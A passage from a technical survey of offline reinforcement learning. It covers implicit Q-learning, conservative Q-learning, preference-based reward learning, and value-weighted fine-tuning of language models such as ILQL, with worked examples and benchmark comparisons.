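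*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) proposed nearly the same algorithm at the same time, and *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) treats its exponential version as equivalent to AWAC on fixed data. *Critic Regularized Regression* also offers a yes-or-no filter, which *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) writes out as a weight of 1 if the estimated advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. In the earlier state with three actions whose advantages were −1, 0 and 2.5, the filter copies only the last action, so the new policy always chooses it, compared with 83 per cent of the time under exponential weights at β = 1. The filter needs no temperature, and no single weight can dominate a batch. However, an advantage of 0.01 counts as much as one of 2.5, so small errors in estimated advantages near zero can change which actions the policy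 copies.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) was an early use of this approach with learned rewards. It labelled a robot's log with a reward model, trained Q on those labels and then trained the policy with critic-regularised regression. The simplest form of this regression copies a recorded action only if its Q-value is higher than that of an action sampled from the current policy. Unseen actions can therefore distort the regression weights as well as the target used to train Q.

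### Penalising unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the value function. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. In a common version, the loss on a recorded step is

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ [target − Q(s, a)]²

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

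The network valued the violent jerk at the drawer, which was not in the recorded data, at 1.3 and a recorded slow pull at 0.9. The exponentials of these values are 3.67 and 2.46, so the jerk accounts for 60 per cent of their sum. The penalty therefore lowers the jerk's value with a gradient of size 0.6α and raises the recorded pull's value with a gradient of the same size. The squared error then moves the recorded pull's value back towards its target, but the jerk has no target, so its value keeps falling.

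Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated average value in each state does not exceed its true value, though the estimates for single actions may still be too high. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every possible action has some probability in the log, which cannot be true of a finite log of continuous actions. The paper reports final returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks.

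CQL deliberately queries unseen actions to lower their values. If the penalty is too strong, it also lowers the values of good but rare actions. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) still list excessive pessimism as a problem, and they reduce it by using several recorded steps in each target.

### The expectile

A learner can avoid unseen actions by using the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where (s′, a′) is the next state and action in the recording. The resulting Q estimates the value of μ. A one-step method then improves on μ only once, by giving more weight to actions with a positive advantage. Its values still reflect what usually happened next, so, like advantage-weighted regression, it has difficulty joining recordings.

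Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, wanted the maximum over actions in the support of μ, computed only from recorded pairs. They obtained it by changing the loss. Ordinary squared error gives the average of the recorded values. If errors on high values cost more than errors on low ones, the fitted number moves up towards the best of them. The τ-expectile of a random quantity x is the number m that minimises the average of

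|τ − 1(x < m)| (x − m)²

where 1(x < m) equals 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. Values above m therefore have weight τ and values below it have weight 1 − τ. At the minimum, the weighted distances on the two sides balance.

Suppose that 75 per cent of the recorded actions in a state have a Q of 0 and 25 per cent have a Q of 10. For τ = 0.9, the balance condition is

0.9 × 0.25 × (10 − m) = 0.1 × 0.75 × m

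which gives m = 7.5. With τ = 0.5 the result is the ordinary mean, 2.5, and with τ = 0.99 it is 9.7. No step in this calculation requires the value of an action outside the log.

### The three losses of implicit Q-learning

IQL trains two value functions in alternation and fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood:

V step: minimise the average of |τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

Q step: minimise the average of (r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

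policy step: maximise the average of exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) log π(a | s)

All three averages run over steps in the log. The V step approximates the value of the best recorded action in each state, and the Q step passes that estimate back to the previous state. After many rounds, the value of the goal reaches states from which no single recording reached the goal. The algorithm evaluates Q only at recorded state-action pairs, so it is in-sample learning in the strict sense. Neither value step uses the policy, so one can train the policy afterwards. In the V and policy steps, Kostrikov and colleagues use the lower of two Q networks' estimates, a standard precaution against overestimates.

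Applying the expectile loss directly to the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), without V, would reward luck. This target varies both because μ chose different actions and because the same action had different outcomes, and an upper expectile would favor high values from either source. For example, suppose a risky action yields 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always yields 4. The safe action is better on average, 4 against 2.5, but an expectile at τ = 0.9 applied to the outcomes would score the risky action at 7.5 and the safe one at 4, so the policy would learn to prefer the risky action.

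With a separate V, the squared loss in the Q step averages the outcomes of each action, giving 2.5 and 4. The V step then takes the expectile of these averages. If μ chose both actions equally often, V is 3.85, and the advantages are −1.35 for the risky action and +0.15 for the safe one. At β = 1/3, the safe action gets 90 times the weight of the risky one. This removes advantage-weighted regression's bias towards lucky outcomes, as long as the Q network averages over similar state-action pairs instead of fitting every target exactly.

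Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 1/3 and τ = 0.7 for locomotion, and β = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 for the mazes, with β converted here from their inverse temperatures. They capped the weights at 100. In the mazes, an action's weight reaches this cap when its advantage is about 0.46.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1,

V(s) → max Q*(s, a), over the actions with μ(a | s) > 0

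where Q* is the optimal value function for an agent that may use only such actions. The proof has three parts. The expectile of a bounded quantity approaches its largest possible value as τ approaches 1. Raising τ never lowers V in any state, even after the change has passed through the whole recursion. And V cannot exceed the maximum on the right, because an expectile always lies within the range of the values it summarises. At τ = 0.5, the same recursion gives the value of μ, so τ sets a position between evaluating the recorded behaviour and full Q-learning within its support.

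The theorem assumes bounded values and exact solutions to both value losses, which would require unlimited data and networks that can represent any function. In a finite log, a rare good action has much less influence. If only 1 per cent of the actions in the example above had a Q of 10, the expectile would be 0.83 at τ = 0.9 and 5 at τ = 0.99. Raising τ further brings V closer to 10, but the estimate then depends on a few steps, including any whose Q is overestimated. For this reason, Kostrikov and colleagues chose τ by task. The theorem provides no rule for choosing τ, and someone who cannot run the resulting policies has no direct way to compare settings.

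The theorem also covers only V, not the policy. The weighted policy step keeps the policy near μ regardless of what V has learned, and later work tested alternatives to this step.

### Results in 2021

An experiment in a small maze shows how IQL differs from one-step methods. The maze is U-shaped, with one start and one goal worth a reward of 10, and a quarter of all moves send the agent to a random place. The dataset contains one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step method's value estimates fell quickly with distance from the goal, because random moves seldom lead there from far away, and its policy was poor. IQL at τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values. It did not have to find the whole optimal trajectory, because it could link useful moves from the random ones.

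The main comparison used the D4RL benchmark, which scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The totals below cover nine locomotion datasets and six Ant Maze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal. David Brandfonbrener and colleagues developed the one-step method. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to an online algorithm.

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant Maze (6 datasets) | Training time |
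|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 | 10 min |
| AWAC | 450.7 | 107.7 | 20 min |
| One-step method | 684.6 | 125.3 | about 20 min |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 | 20 min |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 | 80 min |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 | 20 min |

IQL and CQL effectively tie on locomotion, differing by less than one point per dataset. Those datasets contain many near-optimal runs, so learning to join pieces of different runs helps little.

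Nearly all of the one-step method's Ant Maze score came from the two smallest mazes. Its scores on the four medium and large mazes totalled 0.3, compared with 145.6 for CQL and 228.3 for IQL. The logs for these larger mazes contain few or no complete good routes, and IQL's scores on them rose with τ, as would be expected if its advantage comes from joining partial routes. CQL beat IQL on one of the small mazes, 84.0 to 62.2.

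The gains were much smaller on the benchmark's kitchen and robot-hand tasks. IQL scored 277.9 in total, behavioural cloning 259.0 and CQL 238.2. Kostrikov and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning methods perform about as well as imitation on these tasks.

Each method also continued training online for a million steps on the six mazes and three robot-hand tasks. IQL's total score rose from 408.2 to 597.7, CQL's from 182.8 to 241.0 and AWAC's from 154.4 to 211.4. On the task of moving a ball to a target with the robot hand, IQL went from 0 to 31.0. The comparison somewhat favors IQL, because CQL began online training with an Ant Maze total of 151.5, about half its score in the offline comparison. CQL also had the highest final scores on both small mazes, with 99.4 on each. On the harder mazes, where it started at 23 or lower, it improved little or not at all with online training.

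### IQL in comparisons of 2025 and 2026

These were leading results in 2021. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared IQL with nine other methods on 15 locomotion datasets and six mazes from D4RL. On locomotion, IQL totalled 1,033.1, slightly behind the one-step method at 1,041.2 and well behind SPOT at 1,139.9. SPOT is a 2022 method that constrains the policy to the support of μ. On the mazes, IQL still beat all the older methods, with 392.4 against 359.6 for SPOT and 112.6 for the one-step method.

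Small differences between methods on the locomotion tasks are not very reliable. AWAC's scores on the nine datasets that Kostrikov and colleagues used add up to 658.5 in the newer table and 450.7 in the older one. This gap of about 200 points is far larger than the gaps between most of the methods. However, both tables show the one-step method failing on the mazes.

Mao and colleagues argue that IQL is too conservative when good actions are rare in the log, because its target can use only recorded actions. Their algorithm keeps the expectile loss and the weighted policy step, but first moves each recorded action a short distance in the direction that raises Q. Its scores totalled 1,194.5 on locomotion and 441.6 on the mazes. On the Hopper log of random behaviour, it scored 31.1, compared with 7.9 for IQL. When they allowed larger movements, the scores rose at first and then fell, and in some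 runs the values diverged. IQL's strict rule therefore misses some improvement close to the data, but loosening it too much brings back extrapolation error.

Researchers have largely moved on to harder tests. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench, a newer suite with longer mazes and more complex manipulation. IQL does much worse on OGBench than on D4RL. The averages below cover five goals in each maze and come from the results in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). ReBRAC penalises distance from the recorded actions, FQL uses a generative model as its policy, and ALBUM is the paper's own method.

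| Maze | Behavioural cloning | IQL | FQL | ReBRAC | ALBUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 11 | 53 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| Giant | 0 | 4 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

IQL similarly trails other methods on manipulation tasks. On four tasks with two cubes in *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), IQL scored 27, 1, 0 and 0, while FQL scored 61, 36, 22 and 5. The paper's method averaged 74, but that figure uses the best checkpoint of each training run. On a large maze with changing goals in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), IQL scored 34 and the best method scored 71.

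Some of these tables reuse IQL scores from earlier papers, so they are not all independent evidence. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* and *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) both copy their IQL scores from the 2025 paper that introduced FQL, and *Retimed Bellman Flows* also takes its IQL scores from earlier work. Any weakness in the original tuning of IQL would carry over to each comparison that reuses the scores.

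IQL nevertheless remains in use. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for training that starts offline and continues online, and *RM-VLM* (2026) uses it as the main learner on logs whose rewards come from a vision–language model. On a task that involves closing and locking, FQL succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts and IQL in 53 per cent with the same imperfect labels. The paper attributes the difference to FQL's greater robustness to labelling errors on that task. FQL did worse than IQL on two tasks with cubes.

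## Reward models from comparisons joined to offline learning (2021–2026)

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) treats logged rewards as correct. When the rewards come from a model fitted to human comparisons, some will be wrong, and an offline learner cannot find the errors by trying the actions that the wrong rewards favour. The researchers who first combined such models with offline learning soon found that many standard benchmarks could not show whether the comparisons had helped.

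### Choosing questions from the log

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, built the first version of the pipeline, and Shin and colleagues extended it in 2023 as offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL). Their system chooses its own questions. It starts with a few random pairs of segments and then repeats three steps:

1. Fit several reward networks, each with a different random starting point, to the answers so far.
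2. Draw random pairs of segments from the log and let every network predict which one the person would prefer.
3. Ask the person about the pair that divides the networks most, and add the answer to the data.

An offline algorithm, usually advantage-weighted regression (AWR), then trains the policy on the learned rewards. The networks roughly approximate a distribution over the rewards that fit the answers. If a fraction p of them rank the first segment higher, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split and zero when all agree. The method needs a person who can answer questions while the reward model is training.

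In the main tests, a program answered the questions by preferring the segment with the higher true return. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy AWR learns from the true reward gets 100. Policies learned from disagreement questions scored 93.5 in a small maze and 86.4 in a medium one, compared with 78.2 and 71.6 for random questions. On a traffic-merging task, random questions led to the higher score, 110.1 compared with 89.0, although the paper's discussion states that disagreement questions did better on all five selected tasks.

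Shin and colleagues also taught behaviours that the data had not been collected to show. They used 1,000 random 200-step recordings of a cart with a hinged pole. The pole was upright and in view for 23 steps of an average recording, and for 111 steps under a policy trained from preferences to balance it. Other preferences over the same recordings produced a policy that swung the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps, up from 72, and one that swung it clockwise for 128, up from 71. Because the recordings were the same each time, the preferences must have caused the differences between the policies. In a pilot study, six people each taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, using a log of trips between random points.

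### P-IQL step by step

P-IQL is implicit Q-learning run on rewards learned from preferences. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a baseline under the name Pb-IQL. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Compute r̂(s, a) for every step in the log, and usually rescale the results.
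3. Train V and Q in alternation, with r̂ in place of the true reward.
4. Fit the policy by weighted maximum likelihood, with weights exp((Q − V)/β).

The rescaling in step 2 can change the task, because the level of a learned reward is arbitrary. If a fall ends a recording early, the robot gets more total reward by staying upright when every step's reward is positive, but by falling when every step's reward is negative.

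Reward error enters in step 3, through the target r̂(s, a) + γV(s′). If r̂ is 0.5 too high on a step, Q for that step rises by 0.5, and part of the error propagates to earlier states. The expectile then gives overestimates more weight. Suppose μ chose two actions equally often and both are truly worth 1, but reward errors make the estimates 1.5 and 0.5. Their average is still 1, but their expectile at τ = 0.9 is 1.4, so V is 0.4 too high, and the next Q step passes the excess to the previous state.

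The same error distorts the weights in step 4. The two actions are equally good, but their estimated advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The first action therefore gets 20 times the weight of the second when β = 1/3, and about 22,000 times when β = 0.1. In-sample learning doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out queries about unseen actions and both actions are in the log.

Tu and colleagues give an example in which such an error causes Q-learning to combine the wrong recordings. Two recordings start at the same point, but one reaches the goal by a good route while the other passes through a junction and ends somewhere worse. A third recording starts elsewhere and goes through the same junction to the goal. Its last step has a true reward of 2 but a learned reward of 3. This error makes the combined route through the junction appear better than the good route, so Q-learning selects it. IQL's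 main advantage over AWR is that it can combine recordings, but in this example doing so makes the policy worse.

### Good policies from empty rewards

Before testing their reward learner, Shin and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks needed a reward. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average, and trained AWR on the result. They measured the loss as

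degradation = (true − best trivial) / (true − worst trivial)

where "true" is the return of the policy trained on the true reward, and the trivial results are those of the average reward, the zero reward and a random policy. They set negative values to zero. The table gives seven of the 17 datasets, with returns averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
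|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 670 | 402 | 561 | −286 | 11.4% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20.0% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 57.7% |
| Maze, small | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87.3% |
| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86.3% |

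Only five datasets, the last four in the table and one kitchen task, met the 20 per cent threshold. The kitchen task's 25 per cent comes from scores of just 0.2 and 0.3, and HalfCheetah would miss the 25 per cent threshold used in the 2021 version. Only the two mazes and traffic merging clearly pass.

With a zero reward, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes plain imitation. That is enough when the log comes from an expert, but in the mazes the recorded agent was travelling to random places, so copying it does not lead to the goal.

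The test also depends on the algorithm, because one that gains little from the true reward can lose little without it. On Hopper's medium-replay data, which mix the behaviour of several policies, AWR achieved a return of only 1,046 with the true reward, compared with the 3,405 that Peng and colleagues obtained online. The zero degradation on that dataset may therefore reflect a weakness of AWR as much as a property of the data.

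### The survival instinct

Imitation alone cannot explain how well offline agents sometimes do with wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its own negative. On Hopper, agents trained on these wrong rewards with the ATAC algorithm often did much better than both the policy that produced the data and an imitation of it. Some beat the agent trained on the true reward. ATAC is pessimistic, meaning that it evaluates a policy using a low estimate of its value wherever the data leave that value uncertain.

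Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward while staying within the support of the data for the whole run. They call the tendency to stay there a survival instinct. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain no states after a fall. To stay among recorded states, the robot has to keep hopping, whatever reward it receives. Longer recordings also have higher true returns in most of the Hopper data, so a robot that stays within the data tends to earn a high true return.

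They illustrate this with a small grid in which touching a key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives a reward of −1. Recorded episodes ended early if the agent touched the lava. A pessimistic learner found the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent trained to imitate the same data failed. The imitator chose recorded actions one at a time, and these could still lead it to places where the recordings ended.

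The proof does not list IQL among the algorithms it covers, and IQL has no explicit pessimism. It still sometimes performed well with wrong rewards in the experiments. On the Meta-World tasks, its success rate fell gradually as the reward moved further from the true reward. With a zero reward, IQL has the same fixed point as AWR, where Q and V are zero and the policy imitates the logged behavior.

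The effect disappears when there are many ways to stay within the data. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate whether something went wrong, and agents with wrong rewards at best matched imitation in most cases. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than those with the true one. For preference learning, this means that varied data allows better policies but also makes them depend more on the reward, so mistakes in a reward model do more harm.

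### What a high score shows

A high D4RL score does not by itself show that a reward learned from comparisons helped, because on some datasets a constant reward scores almost as well. On medium-quality HalfCheetah data, for example, Shin and colleagues' disagreement method scored 103 per cent of the true-reward result, and a constant reward scored 97 per cent. In the small maze the figures were 93.5 and 13 per cent, so only the maze result is good evidence of reward learning.

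In *Optimal Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) omit the reward model and give +1 to every step of a preferred segment and −1 to every step of a rejected one. They prove that no other labels between −1 and +1 explain the choices better when each pair is judged once. They also report that, on preference data built from D4RL, algorithms using these labels often do about as well as with the true rewards. This is weak evidence for the labels where an empty reward does as well too.

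Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this control on seven Meta-World tasks. The table shows the four tasks for which they also report results from older preference methods. Every preference method had ten comparisons, and all the policies were trained with IQL.

| Task | Zero reward | Negated reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
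|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push with a wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

On three of these tasks, both older methods did worse than training with no reward. Training with the negated reward also did badly on the two pushing tasks, which shows that the reward affects the policy there. Ten badly chosen comparisons can therefore be worse than none, because the resulting reward model draws the policy away from recorded behaviour that was already fairly good. On soccer, OPRIDE scored only 1.4 points higher than the negated reward, so its score there is weak evidence that it learned what the labels meant.

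### Keeping the policy close to whole recordings

Tu and colleagues respond to bad joins by tying the policy to complete recordings early in training. Their method, DTR, uses a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that receives recent states and actions together with a target for the remaining return, and predicts the recorded action. Because each target comes from a single recording, the model has limited ability to combine recordings. DTR trains it to minimise

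imitation loss − λ · Q(s, â)

where â is the action the model proposes. The coefficient λ grows steadily from zero, so the policy first learns from recordings with high estimated returns and only later follows Q. The proposed actions also enter the target for Q, so the method does query unseen actions.

DTR also changes the rewards. The learned rewards differed little from one step to the next, but stretching their average to a wider range enlarged the errors too. Tu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward network's output separately before averaging.

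DTR, using comparisons from crowdsourced human annotators, averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion datasets, while P-IQL averaged 73.3 and a Decision Transformer alone averaged 67.5. DTR's average fell to 79.6 with a constant λ and to 80.3 without the normalisation. On six robot-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49.1 and P-IQL averaged 38.1.

Shin and colleagues found degradation of 11.4 per cent or less on six of the nine locomotion datasets. DTR's gains on those six may have come from learning better policies in general, not from handling wrong rewards better. Shin and colleagues did not test the robot-hand datasets, and on the two pen tasks the Decision Transformer alone beat DTR.

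### Restricting the actions before training

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) presents PRC, a method that rules out unlikely actions before reinforcement learning begins. PRC first fits a reward model and a policy that imitates the logged data. It then allows only actions within a distance r of the imitator's action, measured separately in each dimension. If the imitator would apply a torque of 0.3 and r is 0.1, the new policy must choose a torque between 0.2 and 0.4. A KL penalty also discourages distant actions, but a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh it, whereas PRC's limit holds whatever the reward. The smaller set of actions also makes the search easier.

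The limit works best when the recorded actions in a state cluster around one value. In the earlier example of steering left or right around an obstacle, a small box around the imitator's average action excludes both safe choices. The box also allows unrecorded actions, which the reward model has to score.

PRC is not fully offline, because after building the box it runs a standard online algorithm that acts in the environment and collects the learned reward. The revised version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), describes this second stage as online reinforcement learning. The comparisons are fixed, but the method needs a simulator or a machine to train on. The 2024 version reports that PRC always improved on the policies behind its datasets. This is a weaker result than the same improvement would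 be for P-IQL, which trains without acting in the environment.

### Asking about values and discounting doubtful ones

Yang and colleagues' method, OPRIDE, changes both the choice of questions and the training of Q. Disagreement about rewards can lead to questions about parts of the log that a good policy would never visit. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function for each reward network and chooses the pair of segments that maximises

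|(V₁(ξ₀) − V₂(ξ₀)) − (V₁(ξ₁) − V₂(ξ₁))|

where V₁ and V₂ are two of these value functions. If they give ξ₀ values of 10 and 3 and ξ₁ values of 9 and 2, the expression is zero. The two functions differ about both segments but agree on which is better, so an answer could not decide between them. If the values for ξ₁ are 2 and 9 instead, the expression is 14, and one answer will count against one of the functions.

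OPRIDE then trains the policy with a lower discount factor on the steps where the Q networks disagree most. A discount of 0.7 to 0.8 worked well. If the next state has an estimated value of 10, a discount of 0.7 passes back 7, where 0.99 would pass back 9.9, so doubtful values have less influence on earlier steps. This is cautious only if values are positive, because a smaller discount on a negative value makes the doubtful step look better.

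With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 67 over ten Meta-World tasks, against 57 for the best alternative and 30 for OPRL. (The paper prints 65.3 for OPRIDE, but its ten task scores average 67.3.) On six Ant Maze datasets the lead was smaller, 56.8 to 52.8.

An ablation on seven tasks tests the two changes separately. Preference Transformer, a reward model that later work on credit assignment builds on, averaged 46. Variable discounts with random questions averaged 58, and adding OPRIDE's questions raised this to 83. Questions chosen by reward disagreement averaged 57, no better than random ones, which conflicts with Shin and colleagues' maze results. Most of OPRIDE's gain came from asking better questions, and a team with a fixed set of old comparisons cannot use that part of the method.

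### Learning the dynamics before the task

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (FB-PbRL) postpones the comparisons until a network has learned where actions lead. For an action a in state s, let M(s, a, x) be the expected discounted number of later visits to x. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) r(x)

If pulling a drawer leads to 5 discounted visits to "open" and 2 to "closed", the action's Q-value is 5 when only "open" earns a reward of 1, and 2 when only "closed" does. For a given policy, the discounted visit counts M do not depend on the reward, so M can be learned from a large unlabelled log.

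The method approximates M by the product of two learned vectors, F(s, a, z) and B(x). The vector z, a list of at most a few hundred numbers, describes the task, and Q becomes F(s, a, z) · z. To find z from comparisons, the method averages B over the steps of each segment and fits

P(person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₀) = σ(z · B(ξ₁) − z · B(ξ₀))

With B fixed, the loss is convex in z, which keeps the search simple. The formula is still a Bradley–Terry model with a reward linear in B, although the paper presents the method as dispensing with a reward model. This reward has far fewer parameters to learn than a network. A second stage then adjusts F, B and z together. The target for F uses actions chosen by the policy, so the learning is not in-sample.

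The researchers avoided D4RL because of the survival instinct. They mainly used logs of undirected exploration from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. A program supplied 2,000 comparisons per task. Each score below is the mean over four tasks in one domain. LiRE learns rewards from ranked lists of segments.

| Domain | Best earlier preference method | Search for z only | With fine-tuning |
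|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 (LiRE) | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 (OPRL) | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 (OPRL) | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 (OPRL) | 69 | 571 |

Much of the gain comes from the representation. When the researchers kept F and B but used an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model for fine-tuning, the method still scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, well above the earlier methods. Cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped score by only about 10 per cent.

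The advantage was less consistent when humans made the comparisons. FB-PbRL scored 71.2 on a button-pressing task, against 70.0 for LiRE. On two pen-handling datasets it scored 89.0 and 70.2, against 75.1 and 76.3 for DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. It also failed on the point-mass task whose goal lay in the bottom right corner, scoring 6 against 53 for OPRL. The researchers attribute this failure mainly to uneven coverage in the log and to short segments that carried little information about rarely visited areas.

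## Value-weighted training of language models on fixed text (2022–2026)

A language model can learn from fixed text by maximizing the same weighted likelihood used to train a robot's policy. The state is the text so far, and the action can be the whole response or just the next token, which models such as GPT-2 choose from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000.

The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens,

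log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so a weight on a response puts the same weight on every token in it. If a 200-token solution goes wrong at token 150, a response-level weight treats the 149 sound tokens before it exactly like the mistake. A token-level weight can tell them apart, but only if a value function has learned to score unfinished text.

### Filtering as a weight of 0 or 1

The most common way to improve a language model using recorded text is to fine-tune it only on the responses that pass some test. This is weighted maximum likelihood with a weight of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

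Filtering out failed responses is a limiting case of weighting responses by exponentiated reward. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, dividing every weight exp(r/β) by exp(1/β) gives a pass a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of exp(−1/β), without changing the best policy. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal, as in plain fine-tuning, while a β close to zero gives failures almost no weight, as in filtering. If a model answers a question correctly 25 per cent of the time, an exact fit to the weighted data raises that to 48 per cent at β = 1, 98 per cent at β = 0.2 and 100 per cent with the filter. With graded rewards, exponential weights also give an excellent response more weight than a good one.

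Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, show how such training relates to the usual goal of maximising expected reward. For any reward that is never negative,

expected reward of π = average over μ of (π/μ) r ≥ average over μ of r (1 + log(π/μ))

because u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u. Apart from terms that do not depend on π, the right-hand side is the average of r log π, the reward-weighted likelihood. The two sides are equal when π = μ, and they separate as the policy changes. If π makes a good response ten times as probable, the true ratio is 10 but the bound counts only 3.3. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same proof for a 0/1 reward and states the assumption behind the equality, that π stays within the support of μ.

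### Implicit language Q-learning

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapted implicit Q-learning to text. Its method, ILQL, fine-tunes one copy of GPT-2 small on the recorded text to model μ. A second copy has three small added networks, or heads. Two heads estimate Q for each possible next token, and the third estimates V for the text so far. A slowly updated copy of this value network supplies stable targets.

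ILQL trains its value estimates with the two value losses of implicit Q-learning, applied at every token. Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with film reviews. Most positive reviews begin "The movie was", but the very best begin "The movie wasn't", like most of the bad ones. Suppose every review with the first opening scores 0.6, while a tenth of those with the second score 1 and the rest score 0, depending on the next token. The second opening averages 0.1, so a one-step method avoids it. ILQL, using an expectile with τ = 0.99, values the second opening at 0.92 and therefore prefers it.

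To generate text, ILQL adjusts the fine-tuned model's probability for each next token a after the text h:

π(a | h) ∝ μ(a | h) exp((Q(h, a) − V(h))/β)

This is the closed-form policy behind advantage-weighted regression, computed directly rather than by training a new network to fit it. If the fine-tuned model begins 80 per cent of reviews with "was" and 20 per cent with "wasn't", at β = 0.1 the adjusted model begins 86 per cent of them with "wasn't".

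Generation, however, again requires Q-values for unseen actions. The expectile step scores only recorded tokens, but the formula needs Q for the whole vocabulary, and the fine-tuned model gives a little probability to tokens that nobody wrote at that point. At β = 0.1, overestimating a token's Q by 1 multiplies its weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, which is enough to make a token with a probability of 0.0001 the most likely choice. ILQL therefore adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning, which lowers Q for tokens other than the recorded one. Because the vocabulary is finite, the penalty takes no more computation than the ordinary training loss of a language model.

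Snell and colleagues also tried fitting a policy with exponential advantage weights, but found this somewhat unstable and suspected that the weights made the gradients too noisy. On a dialogue task, the weighted fit scored −5.96 at its best setting, close to the −5.57 of direct adjustment, but its scores varied much more between settings, with a standard deviation of 2.82 against 0.46. Direct adjustment also lets the user change β without retraining, but ILQL runs two transformers to generate text and takes about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

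### How ILQL compared with simpler methods

In the main dialogue experiment, an agent asked questions about a hidden picture. It lost one point for every turn in which a separate model could not yet identify the picture from the conversation. A second version of the reward also subtracted two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no", and a third extended this penalty to brief replies such as "I can't tell". Another experiment used four million Reddit comments, with rewards of 0, −5 or −10 for toxicity, or 10 for a comment with positive upvotes.

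| Task and reward | ILQL | One-step method | Filtered fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, basic reward | −5.21 | −5.14 | −5.07 | −5.25 |
| Picture, yes/no penalty | −5.57 | −5.91 | −7.48 | −10.85 |
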